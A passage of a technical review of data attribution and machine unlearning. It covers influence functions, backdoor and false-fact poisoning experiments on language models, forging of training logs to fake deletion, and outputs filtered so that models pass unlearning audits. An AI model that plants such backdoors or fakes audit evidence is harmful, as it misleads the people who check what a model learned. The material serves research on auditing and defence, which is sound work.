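| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
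| Small network, clothing photographs | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer language model, English text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The scale of the outputs differs between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Logistic regression has a single minimum, and all its steps are zero to three decimal places. In the networks, nearly all of the distance comes from the first three steps. Bae and colleagues call these steps "gaps" because each one separates the answers to two different questions. They call the last two "errors" because both come from approximating the answer to a single question. The gaps dominate least clearly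 in the language model, where the two errors add up to 8.3, about 5% of the total. That model was tiny by modern standards.

The retraining in this experiment also differs from the retrained reference because it ran 50% longer than the original training, so part of the distance comes from the extra training rather than the missing example. Bae and colleagues regard this effect as a nuisance, and say influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining to the extent that they leave it out. This is a fair point about networks that stopped training early, but a reference that kept to the original schedule would also leave it out.

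### The question that the estimates answer

The fourth version in the list is the new standard, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at the end of training, whether or not training had converged, and let $f(\theta, x_i)$ be the network's output for the input $x_i$. For the removal of $z_k$, the PBRF is

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z_k, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2.$$

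The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to what they were. Its measure of distance is the Bregman divergence,

$$D_i(y, y^s) = L(y, t_i) - L(y^s, t_i) - \nabla_y L(y^s, t_i)^\top (y - y^s),$$

where $t_i$ is the correct output for $x_i$. For half the squared error this is simply half the squared difference between the old and new predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the weights near their old values.

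The PBRF describes where the weights would go if we started from the finished model and cancelled one example's pull on them, while otherwise changing the model's predictions and weights as little as possible. Retraining instead shows which model we would have had if the example had never been in the training data.

For the five numbers, the PBRF and retraining give the same answer if training has finished. With $\theta^s = 5$ and no damping, the PBRF for removing the 11 is 3.5, the mean of the other four numbers. The answers differ if training stops early, say at 4.6. Training to the end without the 11 would still give 3.5, a fall of 1.1, but that figure combines the effect of removing the 11 with the rise of 0.4 that finishing the training would have produced anyway. The PBRF is 3.0, a fall of 1.6, which does not include that rise.

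Influence functions match the PBRF well. On handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes for five networks. The correlation was 0.81 to 0.99 when they measured the actual changes with the PBRF, −0.55 to 0.45 when they retrained from scratch, and −0.28 to 0.51 when they continued training from the finished weights. The last range is far below Koh and Liang's 0.86. The choice of examples may explain some of the difference. Koh and Liang looked at the 100 most influential examples, whereas Bae and colleagues took 20 at random, and removing a random example probably changes the loss so little that chance variation in training can hide the effect.

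Another of their experiments suggests that the estimates do contain information about the effect of actually removing an example. They continued training each network twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and subtracted one result from the other to cancel out the effect of longer training. The correlation between this difference and the influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across four datasets. With a single continued run and no subtraction, the correlation had ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

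The match also weakens as more data are removed. When Bae and colleagues removed larger groups, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew. This defence is therefore less useful for someone studying the effect of deleting 400 documents than for someone studying the effect of deleting one.

### Fixing the question in advance

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, extend the argument from influence functions to attribution methods in general. They hold that "the influence of this example" has no definite meaning until somebody has chosen three things: a behaviour $B$ to measure, an intervention $\mathcal{P}$ on the example, and a training process $\mathcal{T}$ that turns the intervention into a new model. The influence of example $k$ on a query $q$ is then

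$$I(q, k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q; \theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q; \theta_D)\big],$$

where $\theta_D$ is the original model and $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ the counterfactual one that the process produces. The average is over any randomness in training.

In these terms, leave-one-out removes the example and retrains. A classical influence function gives the example a tiny amount of extra weight and lets the parameters settle in the nearest minimum. Gradient similarity, a simpler method, takes one training step on the example and measures the effect on the query. If two methods differ in any of the three choices, they estimate different quantities, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is inaccurate.

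Li and colleagues tested how much each choice matters by training a logistic regression model on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing photographs. The model's loss has a single minimum, so they could calculate the influences accurately instead of estimating them. They ranked 1,000 training images by influence on each of 1,000 queries, changed one choice, and ranked them again. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of images in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

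| Choice that changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss; lead of the right class over the best wrong one | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss; raw score of the right class | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal; extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal; extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One training step; five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One training step; settling in the new minimum | 0.043 |

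The last row means that a perfect gradient-similarity method and a perfect influence function would rank the same images in almost unrelated orders. Removal and a tiny reweighting agree almost completely here, as they should in a model with one minimum. In a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, they showed almost no agreement, with values of −0.05 and 0.06 for two different weights.

The choice of behaviour gets little attention in other work, which mostly uses the loss by default. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. They had made the answer wrong in 500 of these and swapped in an explanation from a different question in another 500. They then used four attribution methods to look for each kind of corruption, and scored the rankings from 0 to 1, with about 0.1 expected from chance. The methods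 scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding wrong answers when the behaviour was the model's score for the answer or the answer's lead over the alternatives, and 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. The order reversed for swapped explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer's lead.

A second experiment used a backdoor. In 500 examples, a certain phrase appeared in a certain context with a wrong answer. Another 500 had the phrase in a different context with the right answer. The fine-tuned model learned the rule, giving the wrong answer in 81% of the cases where it applied. TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities from several points in training, scored 0.872 at finding the poisoned examples when the behaviour was measured by the answer's score. It scored 0.481 when the measure was the loss on the whole response, and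 0.104, no better than chance, when it was the loss on the explanation. The three measures ranked in the same order in two other language models, though the best score was only 0.464 in Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned the backdoor less well.

### Is the new target worth hitting?

A sceptic could say that the PBRF is a test designed to fit influence functions, because Bae and colleagues arrived at it by working backwards from what influence functions compute. They prove that, after the linear and quadratic approximations in step five, the PBRF is identical to the damped influence function. A high correlation between the two therefore shows that those approximations are good. It doesn't show whether the example had any real effect on the model, which is what someone wants to know when they ask whether a document taught a model a false claim.

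Bae and colleagues reply that the usual applications don't need an exact prediction of retraining. In one test they gave random labels to 10% of the images in a set of handwritten digits. Checking the 20% of images with the highest PBRF scores was enough to find more than 80% of the mislabelled ones, and influence functions did about as well. This makes the scores useful, but finding a bad label doesn't show what it did to the model. Removing the examples that a method ranks highest and training again is a more direct test, and its outcome doesn't depend on anyone's choice of target.

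Li and colleagues ran that test on the classical influence function, computed with LiSSA. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong, removed the 10% of images with the most harmful estimated influence, and retrained from scratch. Test accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points when they estimated influence on the correct class's lead, 1.4 points when they used the loss, and 0.1 points when they used the raw score. Removing a random 10% lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Results varied by about a point across three runs, so the 2.2-point gain is reasonably secure, but its advantage over the 1.4-point gain is not.

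The backdoor gave a much larger effect. After Li and colleagues removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest using the answer's score, the retrained model followed the hidden rule in 5.3% of cases, down from 80.9%. Removing the 500 poisoned examples gave 5.0%, and removing 500 at random changed nothing. Removing the examples ranked highest by gradient similarity or TRAK left the rate at around 80% for every behaviour Li and colleagues tried. So attribution can find the data responsible for a behaviour in a language model, but this evidence comes from TracIn, and they did not test the classical influence function on language models.

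Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models, did test versions of it. They taught models false facts by changing the answers in half of the training examples about certain entities, for instance from "Italy" to "Canada". They then took held-out questions to which a model consistently gave the planted answer, used each method to find the ten most influential training examples per entity, removed them and retrained. The table shows the share of planted answers that remained after retraining.

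| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 17.9% | 22.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% |
| DataInf (influence function) | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| EKFAC (influence function) | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 12.7% | 10.2% |

The test used only questions that the original model had got wrong in every trial, so some of the fall would probably have happened after any retraining, and there was no random removal for comparison. The differences between methods are more informative. EKFAC and DataInf, which both approximate the inverse Hessian, did better than the plain dot product of gradients, which ignores it, so information about curvature seems to help. But cosine similarity, which also ignores curvature and only corrects for the length of the gradients, did better still. That result would be surprising if closeness to the PBRF were what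 mattered for finding responsible data. Neither influence function could be run on the 8-billion-parameter model, where cosine similarity left just 1% of the planted answers.

A related experiment by Jiao and colleagues shows why removing documents and retraining is a better test of a method than checking whether it finds the documents that state a fact. With true facts and the Llama-3.1-8B model, keyword search put 87% of the supporting documents among its top 50 results, while LESS, a refinement of gradient cosine similarity, put only 4% there. But when the researchers removed each method's top ten documents and retrained, the model still gave the right answer 39% of the time with keyword search and 29% with LESS. Some of the documents that mattered most to the model evidently did not state the fact.

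Their results for unsafe behaviour are noisier. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones, removed the 30 that LESS ranked highest, and retrained. The rate of seriously unsafe responses fell in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In one, it dropped from 40.7% to 22.7%, but the rate was 32.0% for a model trained on no unsafe examples, so chance probably accounts for a good part of the drop.

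These experiments support attribution as a whole more strongly than they support the PBRF. A high score can identify data with a real effect, sometimes a very large one, but the evidence for that comes from retraining, and the most successful methods in the language-model tests were not the ones designed to approximate the PBRF. The PBRF remains a sensible standard for checking the output of a faster solver, but showing that particular data caused a behaviour requires removing the data and training again.

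## The view that no finished model can prove its data were deleted

A researcher who removes data and retrains knows what went into the new model, but someone who receives only the finished weights doesn't. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting the weights can't show whether data were deleted, because training on different datasets can lead to the same model. A model could be identical to one retrained without the deleted data and still have been trained on data its owner promised to delete.

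### Swapping the batches in a training log

Thudi and colleagues imagine a dishonest developer who keeps a model unchanged and tries to persuade a verifier that it was never trained on a certain example. The developer's evidence is a training log, known as a proof of learning. Each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The log lists the weights before each step, the batch and the settings. A verifier repeats a step and accepts it if the result lies within a small distance $\tau$ of the next weights in the log. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, and different hardware may add them in a different order.

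Estimating the mean of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 by gradient descent shows how the trick works. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for a number $x$ is the current estimate minus $x$. If the estimate is 5 and the next batch is 3 and 4, the gradients are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. A batch of 2 and 5 has gradients of 3 and 0, which also average 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, either batch moves the estimate to 4.85. A developer who has to delete the 4 can therefore log the batch as 2 and 5, which Thudi and colleagues call forging, and a verifier who recomputes the step will still get 4.85.

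In a real network, exact matches are hard to find, so the developer looks for close ones:

1. Find every step whose batch contained the example.
2. For each of these steps, draw many random batches from the remaining data.
3. Work out where each batch would have moved the weights, and pick the one that lands closest to the next weights in the log.
4. Write that batch into the log and leave all the weights as they were.

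Large batches make forgery easier. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of $\sigma^2$, the average over a batch of $b$ examples has a variance of $\sigma^2/b$, so any two large random batches move the weights in nearly the same way. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, the probability that a forgery succeeds approaches 1 as the batches grow. In their experiment, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits in batches of 1,000, and the forged steps missed the logged weights by about $10^{-6}$. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error was still below $10^{-4}$.

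Proof of learning was meant to catch a thief who has stolen a finished model and would have to invent its whole training history. A developer who fakes a deletion already has the genuine log and needs to change only a few entries. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim of deletion is a claim about a procedure. Because neither the weights nor the log shows which data were used, the most a developer can offer for audit is evidence of having run a particular algorithm.

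### Whether the reference exists, and whether anyone can check it

Thudi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that closeness to a retrained model is the wrong definition of unlearning, since the same weights can count as both unlearned and not unlearned. This confuses what retraining would produce with what a log can prove. In the toy example, the retrained reference exists regardless of the log. It is the mean without the 4, which is 5.25 rather than the original 5. The forged log shows that certain hand-picked batches could have produced the same weights, but not that the usual procedure would have picked them.

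The difference comes from what counts as a possible training run. Thudi and colleagues allow any choice and order of batches, whereas the $A$ in $A(D \setminus S)$ includes a rule for drawing them. They extend their argument from single models to distributions of models only by changing how often each batch is drawn, which makes it a different training procedure. The definition therefore still holds, at least for a fixed procedure, though how much models differ between seeds is a separate problem. The argument does show that one model's closeness to the reference cannot prove that its developer deleted anything.

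An auditor can also check the log against the batch rule. If the procedure must use every number once before repeating any, the auditor can detect the forgery from the log alone, because the 2 and the 5 appear twice in one pass and the 3 never does.

### How good the substitutes are

An error of $10^{-6}$ has to be judged against the errors that honest recomputation produces. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* by repeating genuine training steps and running the published forging attacks. The forged steps often had errors several orders of magnitude larger than the honest ones, so a verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of ordinary hardware noise would catch them. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, reports that forged logs reliably pass at a tolerance of $10^{-3}$.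 The two findings are compatible, because a loose enough tolerance will let almost any forgery through.

Baluta and colleagues would allow no error. They argue that computer arithmetic is deterministic, and they prove that the existing attacks can't reach zero error. Suliman and colleagues reply that this rule works only if the verifier has the original hardware and software, which is often impossible.

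A better attack might still find exact substitutes. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues turn the search into a system of linear equations, which can have infinitely many solutions. Most are useless to a forger because an image needs pixel values between 0 and 255 and a valid label. The researchers conjecture that finding a usable solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

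Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, show how rare good substitutes are. Under mild assumptions, the volume of data points whose gradient lies within $\tau$ of the target shrinks at least as fast as

$$\tau^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in a data point and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 10, making the tolerance ten times stricter makes this bound 100,000 times smaller. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would have to use very unusual data, which an auditor could in principle spot with statistical tests. The inference is weaker than the theorem, since a forger searches for substitutes instead of waiting to draw one by chance, and rarity alone doesn't tell us how hard the search is.

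Together, these results strongly suggest that a full training log has some value as evidence if an auditor can see the data and repeat the steps within a strict tolerance. They don't help someone who has only the finished weights, because that person has no steps to repeat.

### Choosing the randomness afterwards

Developers can also cheat without altering any batches. The usual definition of approximate unlearning compares distributions, so a test has to compare many unlearned models with many retrained ones. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, point out that a developer can pass without deleting anything if it may use fresh randomness for each check and isn't required to use the original seeds and procedure. In a simple version, the developer makes 1,000 candidate models and submits the 50 that look most like retrained ones, although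 the test assumes a random sample.

Committing in advance would prevent much of this. Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the dataset, the code and the seeds. A hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal a file's contents but lets anyone with the file confirm that nobody has altered it. After a deletion request, the developer repeats the training with the same seeds and the smaller dataset, and an auditor recomputes some of the steps. The developer can no longer try seeds until one gives a convenient result. The developer also can't substitute 2 and 5 for 3 and 4, because the committed seed and code already determine every batch.

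Thudi and colleagues doubt that fixed logs would be enough, since a developer could train once, forge a second log from the first and present the forgery as the original. A rule against training twice would be hard to enforce. They see more promise in verifiable computation, in which a cryptographic proof shows that a stated computation ran on stated data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes such a framework for unlearning. It is designed to resist forging and uses zero-knowledge proofs, which don't reveal the data to the verifier. But such a proof can't show where the data came from. It will still be valid if the dataset contains a copy of the deleted document under another name, so Thudi and colleagues also call for controls on the origin of data.

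### Auditing the algorithm

If deletion is a property of a procedure, one way to test it is to run the procedure many times. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* does this with an unusually well-informed auditor, who knows the initial weights and the order of the data and can rerun training and unlearning at will. Apart from the answer, the only thing hidden from the auditor is the random noise that the algorithms add during a run.

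The auditor divides the candidate forget data into batches. In each run, the model trains on a random half of the batches and then unlearns them, and it never sees the other half. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which half each batch belongs to, but may pass on uncertain ones. Fifty practice runs show how confident the model tends to be on each example when it has been unlearned and when it was never seen. If unlearning works, unlearned batches should look like unseen ones, and the auditor should be right about half the time. If the auditor does better, the result gives a lower bound, at 95% confidence, on $\varepsilon$, the parameter that limits how far unlearned and retrained models may differ.

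The table shows these lower bounds for three methods that have no valid guarantee for neural networks. The first two columns of results are for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and the last is for a model that predicts the text of Shakespeare's plays letter by letter.

| Method | Photographs, random forget set | Photographs, forget set mostly from separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
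| Newton-style update using the Hessian | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| More training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

An $\varepsilon$ of 80 lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of up to $e^{80}$, which is effectively no protection. The Newton-style method's guarantee is proven only for convex losses, which are shaped like a single bowl. Neural network losses aren't convex, and the audit showed that the guarantee doesn't hold for them.

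Two methods with proofs that cover neural networks did far better. One of them, model clipping, scored about zero throughout, even with settings that promised only an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, so the test may have been too weak to detect what remained. On two simple convex problems, methods with a promised $\varepsilon$ of 5 produced measured bounds of only 0.01 and 0.45. The main test also sets $\delta$ to zero, so strictly it refutes only guarantees without that small additive allowance.

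This audit fits the conclusion of Thudi and colleagues well because it judges an algorithm rather than a particular model. For the same reason, someone still has to show that the developer applied the algorithm to the model now in use.

### Tests that use only the model's outputs

Users of a deployed model can usually see only its answers. A common test is membership inference. As used in MUSE, it gives a score of 0.5 when the model responds to deleted and unseen records alike. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found that a model can fail this test even if it never trained on the deleted records. They fine-tuned two language models on excerpts from books, then repeated the fine-tuning without the records to be deleted. The retrained models scored 0.257 and 0.122.

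The comparison was probably at fault. The deleted books had probably been in the models' original pretraining data, and the "unseen" books probably hadn't, so the two groups differed before fine-tuning. For the model that scored 0.257, Gulati and Wunder switched to comparison books from the same source as the deleted ones, and the score rose to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the failure, and only for that model. They propose trying the test on a retrained model first and trusting the test only if that model passes. On scientific papers, where one retrained model did pass, none of the three approximate methods they tried met all their requirements, which also covered changes to other data and loss of general ability.

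Xu and Strohmer want a criterion that needs no retrained model. Suppose that somebody tosses a fair coin to decide whether the model's next input comes from the retain data alone or from a mixture of retain and forget data. An observer sees only the output $\hat Y$ and tries to guess the source. The model satisfies $\varepsilon$-marginal unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible outputs,

$$\left| \log \frac{\Pr(\text{mixture} \mid \hat{Y} \in R)}{\Pr(\text{retain only} \mid \hat{Y} \in R)} \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

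With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the observer can be at most about 52.5% sure of either answer. An auditor can estimate this from inputs and outputs alone. Xu and Strohmer also prove that a model that passes, and performs well on the retain data, must give outputs close to those of a well-performing retrained model. But their bound on the difference includes a term for how differently the *retrained* model responds to the two sources, and calculating that term requires retraining.

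The criterion also can't show that a deletion took place. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, the original model may treat both sources alike and pass unchanged. Xu and Strohmer would say that such a forget set contributes no information of its own. That is a reasonable position on what a model reveals, but it won't satisfy someone who asked for their record to be removed.

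### Evidence that the developer computes

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, start from what a developer owes to that person. They define auditability through the gap between the original model $\theta_0$ and the unlearned model $\theta_u$. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$G(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \big].$$

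A large gap means the answer has become much less probable. Auditability is the chance that a random forget-set example has a larger gap than a random retain-set example, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU and MUSE. They measured forgetting, retained ability, auditability and how well the answers conceal the deletion, and none of the methods did well on all four.

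The paper's own method has two stages. The first, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further until the gap on the forget set reaches about 6, which makes each token of an answer roughly 400 times less probable on average, while the gap on retained data stays near zero. Outsiders can easily notice a gap that wide, so the second stage, GapVeil, hides it. The system drafts each reply with the original model, measures the gap, and rejects the draft if the gap is too large. It then retries up to three times with the rejected words blocked. On the largest TOFU forget set, with an 8-billion-parameter model, average auditability rose from 0.944 to 0.997 and average concealment from 0.753 to 0.993. On MUSE's news articles, auditability rose from 0.846 to 0.993, but the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

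GapVeil gets these good scores even though it has deleted nothing from the model that writes its replies. It is an output filter in the terms that Yoon and colleagues propose. The audit measures whether the developer has made certain answers improbable in a second model, and the developer can train directly for that result, as GapWiden does. The audit could also fail a correct deletion, because the gap after retraining would be close to zero if other documents taught the model the same facts. The calculation needs both models, so the person who asked for the deletion has to trust the developer's figures.

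Outsiders can't easily check those figures. Tiwary and colleagues regard membership inference by outsiders as weak and confounded evidence about language models. Retraining from scratch wouldn't remove the difficulty, because an outsider sees even less than the weights. However long an outsider questioned a perfectly retrained model, a carefully filtered original model could have given the same answers. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need a record of how the developer made the model and an auditor with enough access to check it.

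## The view that safety needs a different target from privacy

A developer can delete documents, and prove it to an auditor, without making the model any safer. If the developer removes twenty documents on making a nerve agent but hundreds of others cover the same chemistry, a model retrained without the twenty will probably explain how to make the agent just as well. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore propose two definitions, one for removing the listed documents and one for removing the knowledge they contain.

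### Untraining and unlearning

The terms "untraining" and "unlearning" come from the difference between training and learning. Training fits a model to a finite list of examples, and learning means the model also does well on new examples of the same kind. Untraining undoes the effect of the listed examples, while unlearning removes the whole behaviour or concept they represent.

Let $S$ be the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ every example in the training data that shows the behaviour, so that $S$ is part or all of $S^{\text{full}}$. Then

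$$\text{untraining:}\quad U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S),$$
$$\text{unlearning:}\quad U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}),$$

where $\approx$ means that the two distributions of models are hard to tell apart. For untraining, this is the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition from privacy research. For unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues leave the measure of closeness open and call their definition a sketch. The algorithm receives the same forget set in both cases, so an unlearning algorithm has to work out from a few examples what else should go. The two aims coincide if the forget set already contains every example of the behaviour.

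Both definitions use a retrained model as the reference and differ only in which data must be left out of its training. The terminology is confusing because Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for exactly what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining".

A simple mean shows how far apart the two references can be. If the data are 2, 3, 4, 5 and a hundred copies of 11, the mean is about 10.71. When the forget set is a single 11, untraining lowers the mean by less than 0.003, while unlearning, which removes every 11, lowers it to 3.5.

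Triantafillou and colleagues make the same point with a forget set that the model never memorized. Untraining should leave such a model unchanged because it already resembles its reference, but unlearning has to change it a great deal because a model that never saw any example of the behaviour would be very different.

Low memorization scores are not quite enough for this conclusion, because the forget set also has to be a small part of what the model learned the behaviour from. Each of the hundred 11s has almost no effect by itself, but a forget set that listed all of them would require a mean of 3.5 under either definition. Their second example, a model trained with differential privacy, allows for the size of the forget set. Differential privacy limits the effect of any single record, so untraining one record requires no change, but the limit loosens as the forget set grows. With an $\varepsilon$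 of 0.1, removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1. For 100 records the limit is a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which guarantees very little.

In safety research, the forget set may not have been in the training data. Researchers usually start from a large pretrained model whose corpus they did not choose, and collect examples of the dangerous material themselves. If none of those examples were in the corpus, the untraining target is the original model.

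Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data. In that work, algorithms designed for a forget set containing all the corrupted examples failed badly when only some of them had been identified. People removing dangerous knowledge have nearly always identified only some of the relevant examples.

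### What a membership test can tell

Membership inference suits untraining, because the reference never saw the forget set and a successfully untrained model shouldn't give it away.

A model can pass the unlearning test without having forgotten anything. If it never memorized the forget set, it may respond to those examples much as it would to unseen text on the same subject. An attacker trying to tell the two apart will then do little better than chance even before any unlearning, although the model still knows the subject. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an attacker might even detect *other* examples of the same behaviour in the training data. For safety, a more direct test is to try hard to extract the dangerous information from the model.

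### Capabilities with no identifiable source

The definition of unlearning needs an $S^{\text{full}}$, and some capabilities have no sensible one. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which an image model could pick up from almost any photograph. They exclude such capabilities and say that removing them may require a different definition.

Some researchers count dangerous knowledge about weapons as a case for unlearning, but it is doubtful that all of it belongs there. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, typically a specific fact or pattern, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge across fields. A published recipe has identifiable sources, but the ability to plan a synthesis draws on general chemistry and reasoning, so a model that has lost one route might reconstruct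 it or find another. Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because a deletion request concerns specific data.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry in *From Dormant to Deleted* about experiments on unlearning bioweapons knowledge. It is hard to say where permissible biology ends, and harder to find every training example that contributed to the forbidden part. If a model answers a dangerous question after unlearning, the method may have failed, or the model may have inferred the answer from material it was supposed to keep.

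### Removal and suppression

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish instead between removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters, and retraining without the data is the clearest way to do it. Suppression makes unwanted content less likely to appear in the output, through further training, editing or a filter around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "unlearning" in the second sense when it describes algorithms that suppress abilities related to biological threats.

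Suppression isn't enough where a law requires data to be removed, because the information may still be in the parameters. Bogen and colleagues focus more on the opposite mistake of assuming that removing data controls what a model can produce.

Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can draw a recognisable Mickey because people had shared their own photographs of him, such as ones taken at Disney World. Excluding more data might prevent this, but it can also remove knowledge that a model needs to be useful. For example, a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, but a model trained without that material would be of little use to a chemist.

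Users can also supply the deleted information in a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as though it had never been deleted. A perfectly retrained model has the same weakness, so no choice of forget set will fix it.

Finally, harm depends on what the user already knows. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who has found a recipe for a toxic molecule elsewhere and asks a model to explain the difficult steps or supply one missing reaction that is harmless by itself. The model's answer could be ordinary chemistry. Bogen and colleagues say unlearning may make some unsafe outputs less likely, but they don't think it can control what people do with the model's other outputs.

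Barez and colleagues add that removing dangerous knowledge can weaken a model's defences. A model that knows nothing about security flaws may miss them in code, including its own. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one response, in which the developer gives the public a version of the model without the capability and gives users it has vetted a version with it.

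### The cost of bringing a capability back

That paper also gives a criterion for complete removal, which is that restoring a capability should take about as much training as creating it in a model that never had it. The criterion still involves a reference model, but it compares the two models by how much further training each needs to reach a given level, rather than by their current answers. The paper adds that even a partial increase in the training needed would reduce risk, particularly for models whose weights the developer keeps private.

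Siddiqui and colleagues put a version of this test into practice with small image classifiers, for which they could train the reference. Let $\theta_u$ be the unlearned model and $\theta_r$ the retrained one. Both get the same further training, $A'$, on the retain set plus a few examples $S_{\text{re}}$ from the forget set. The unlearned model is tamper-resistant if

$$\text{acc}\big(A'(\theta_u, S_{\text{re}})\big) \le \text{acc}\big(A'(\theta_r, S_{\text{re}})\big),$$

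where accuracy is measured on the forget-set examples that neither model has just practised. This holds the amount of training fixed and compares the results, whereas the DeepMind criterion fixes the result and compares the cost.

In one experiment the forget set consisted of unusual aeroplane photographs, a tenth of the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. After unlearning, many methods gave about 50% accuracy on these photographs, the same as the retrained model. Siddiqui and colleagues then continued training on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100% for many of the unlearned models but stayed at 50% for the retrained one. Since the retrained model had the same additional training and did not improve, the unlearned models must have kept information about the forget set. Typical photographs showed no such contrast, as expected, because a model hardly needs to memorize them.

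The unlearned and retrained models can therefore match in accuracy but differ greatly in how much further training they need to learn the removed material. This could not happen if they had the same distribution of *weights*, because models with identical weights respond identically to further training.

Measuring the effort of relearning is less straightforward for a language model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several unlearning methods by fine-tuning the models on hazardous biology questions. It reports that some methods slowed relearning, but only at smaller learning rates, meaning smaller changes to the weights at each step. An attacker can choose a larger learning rate. The relevant measure is the least effort a capable attacker would need, and any experiment gives only an upper limit on that effort.

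Hazardous knowledge can also be hard to relearn because unlearning has damaged the model's general ability to learn. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), versions of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with the methods RMU and Adaptive-RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions after modest retraining. Other versions regained little because their general behaviour had collapsed. A test of how hard the knowledge is to relearn therefore has to include a test of ordinary ability.

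### Three targets for one model

A third possible target is a hard limit on what a system may do, defined without a reference. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues for such limits, which would hold whatever the context and however cleverly someone asks. For example, a system would be barred from giving detailed instructions for making a pathogen deadlier, even to a user who claimed to be a teacher. In practice, developers set capability thresholds, which the DeepMind paper defines as levels at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. This definition is also counterfactual, but it compares against a world in which the person lacks the model, regardless of what the model was trained on.

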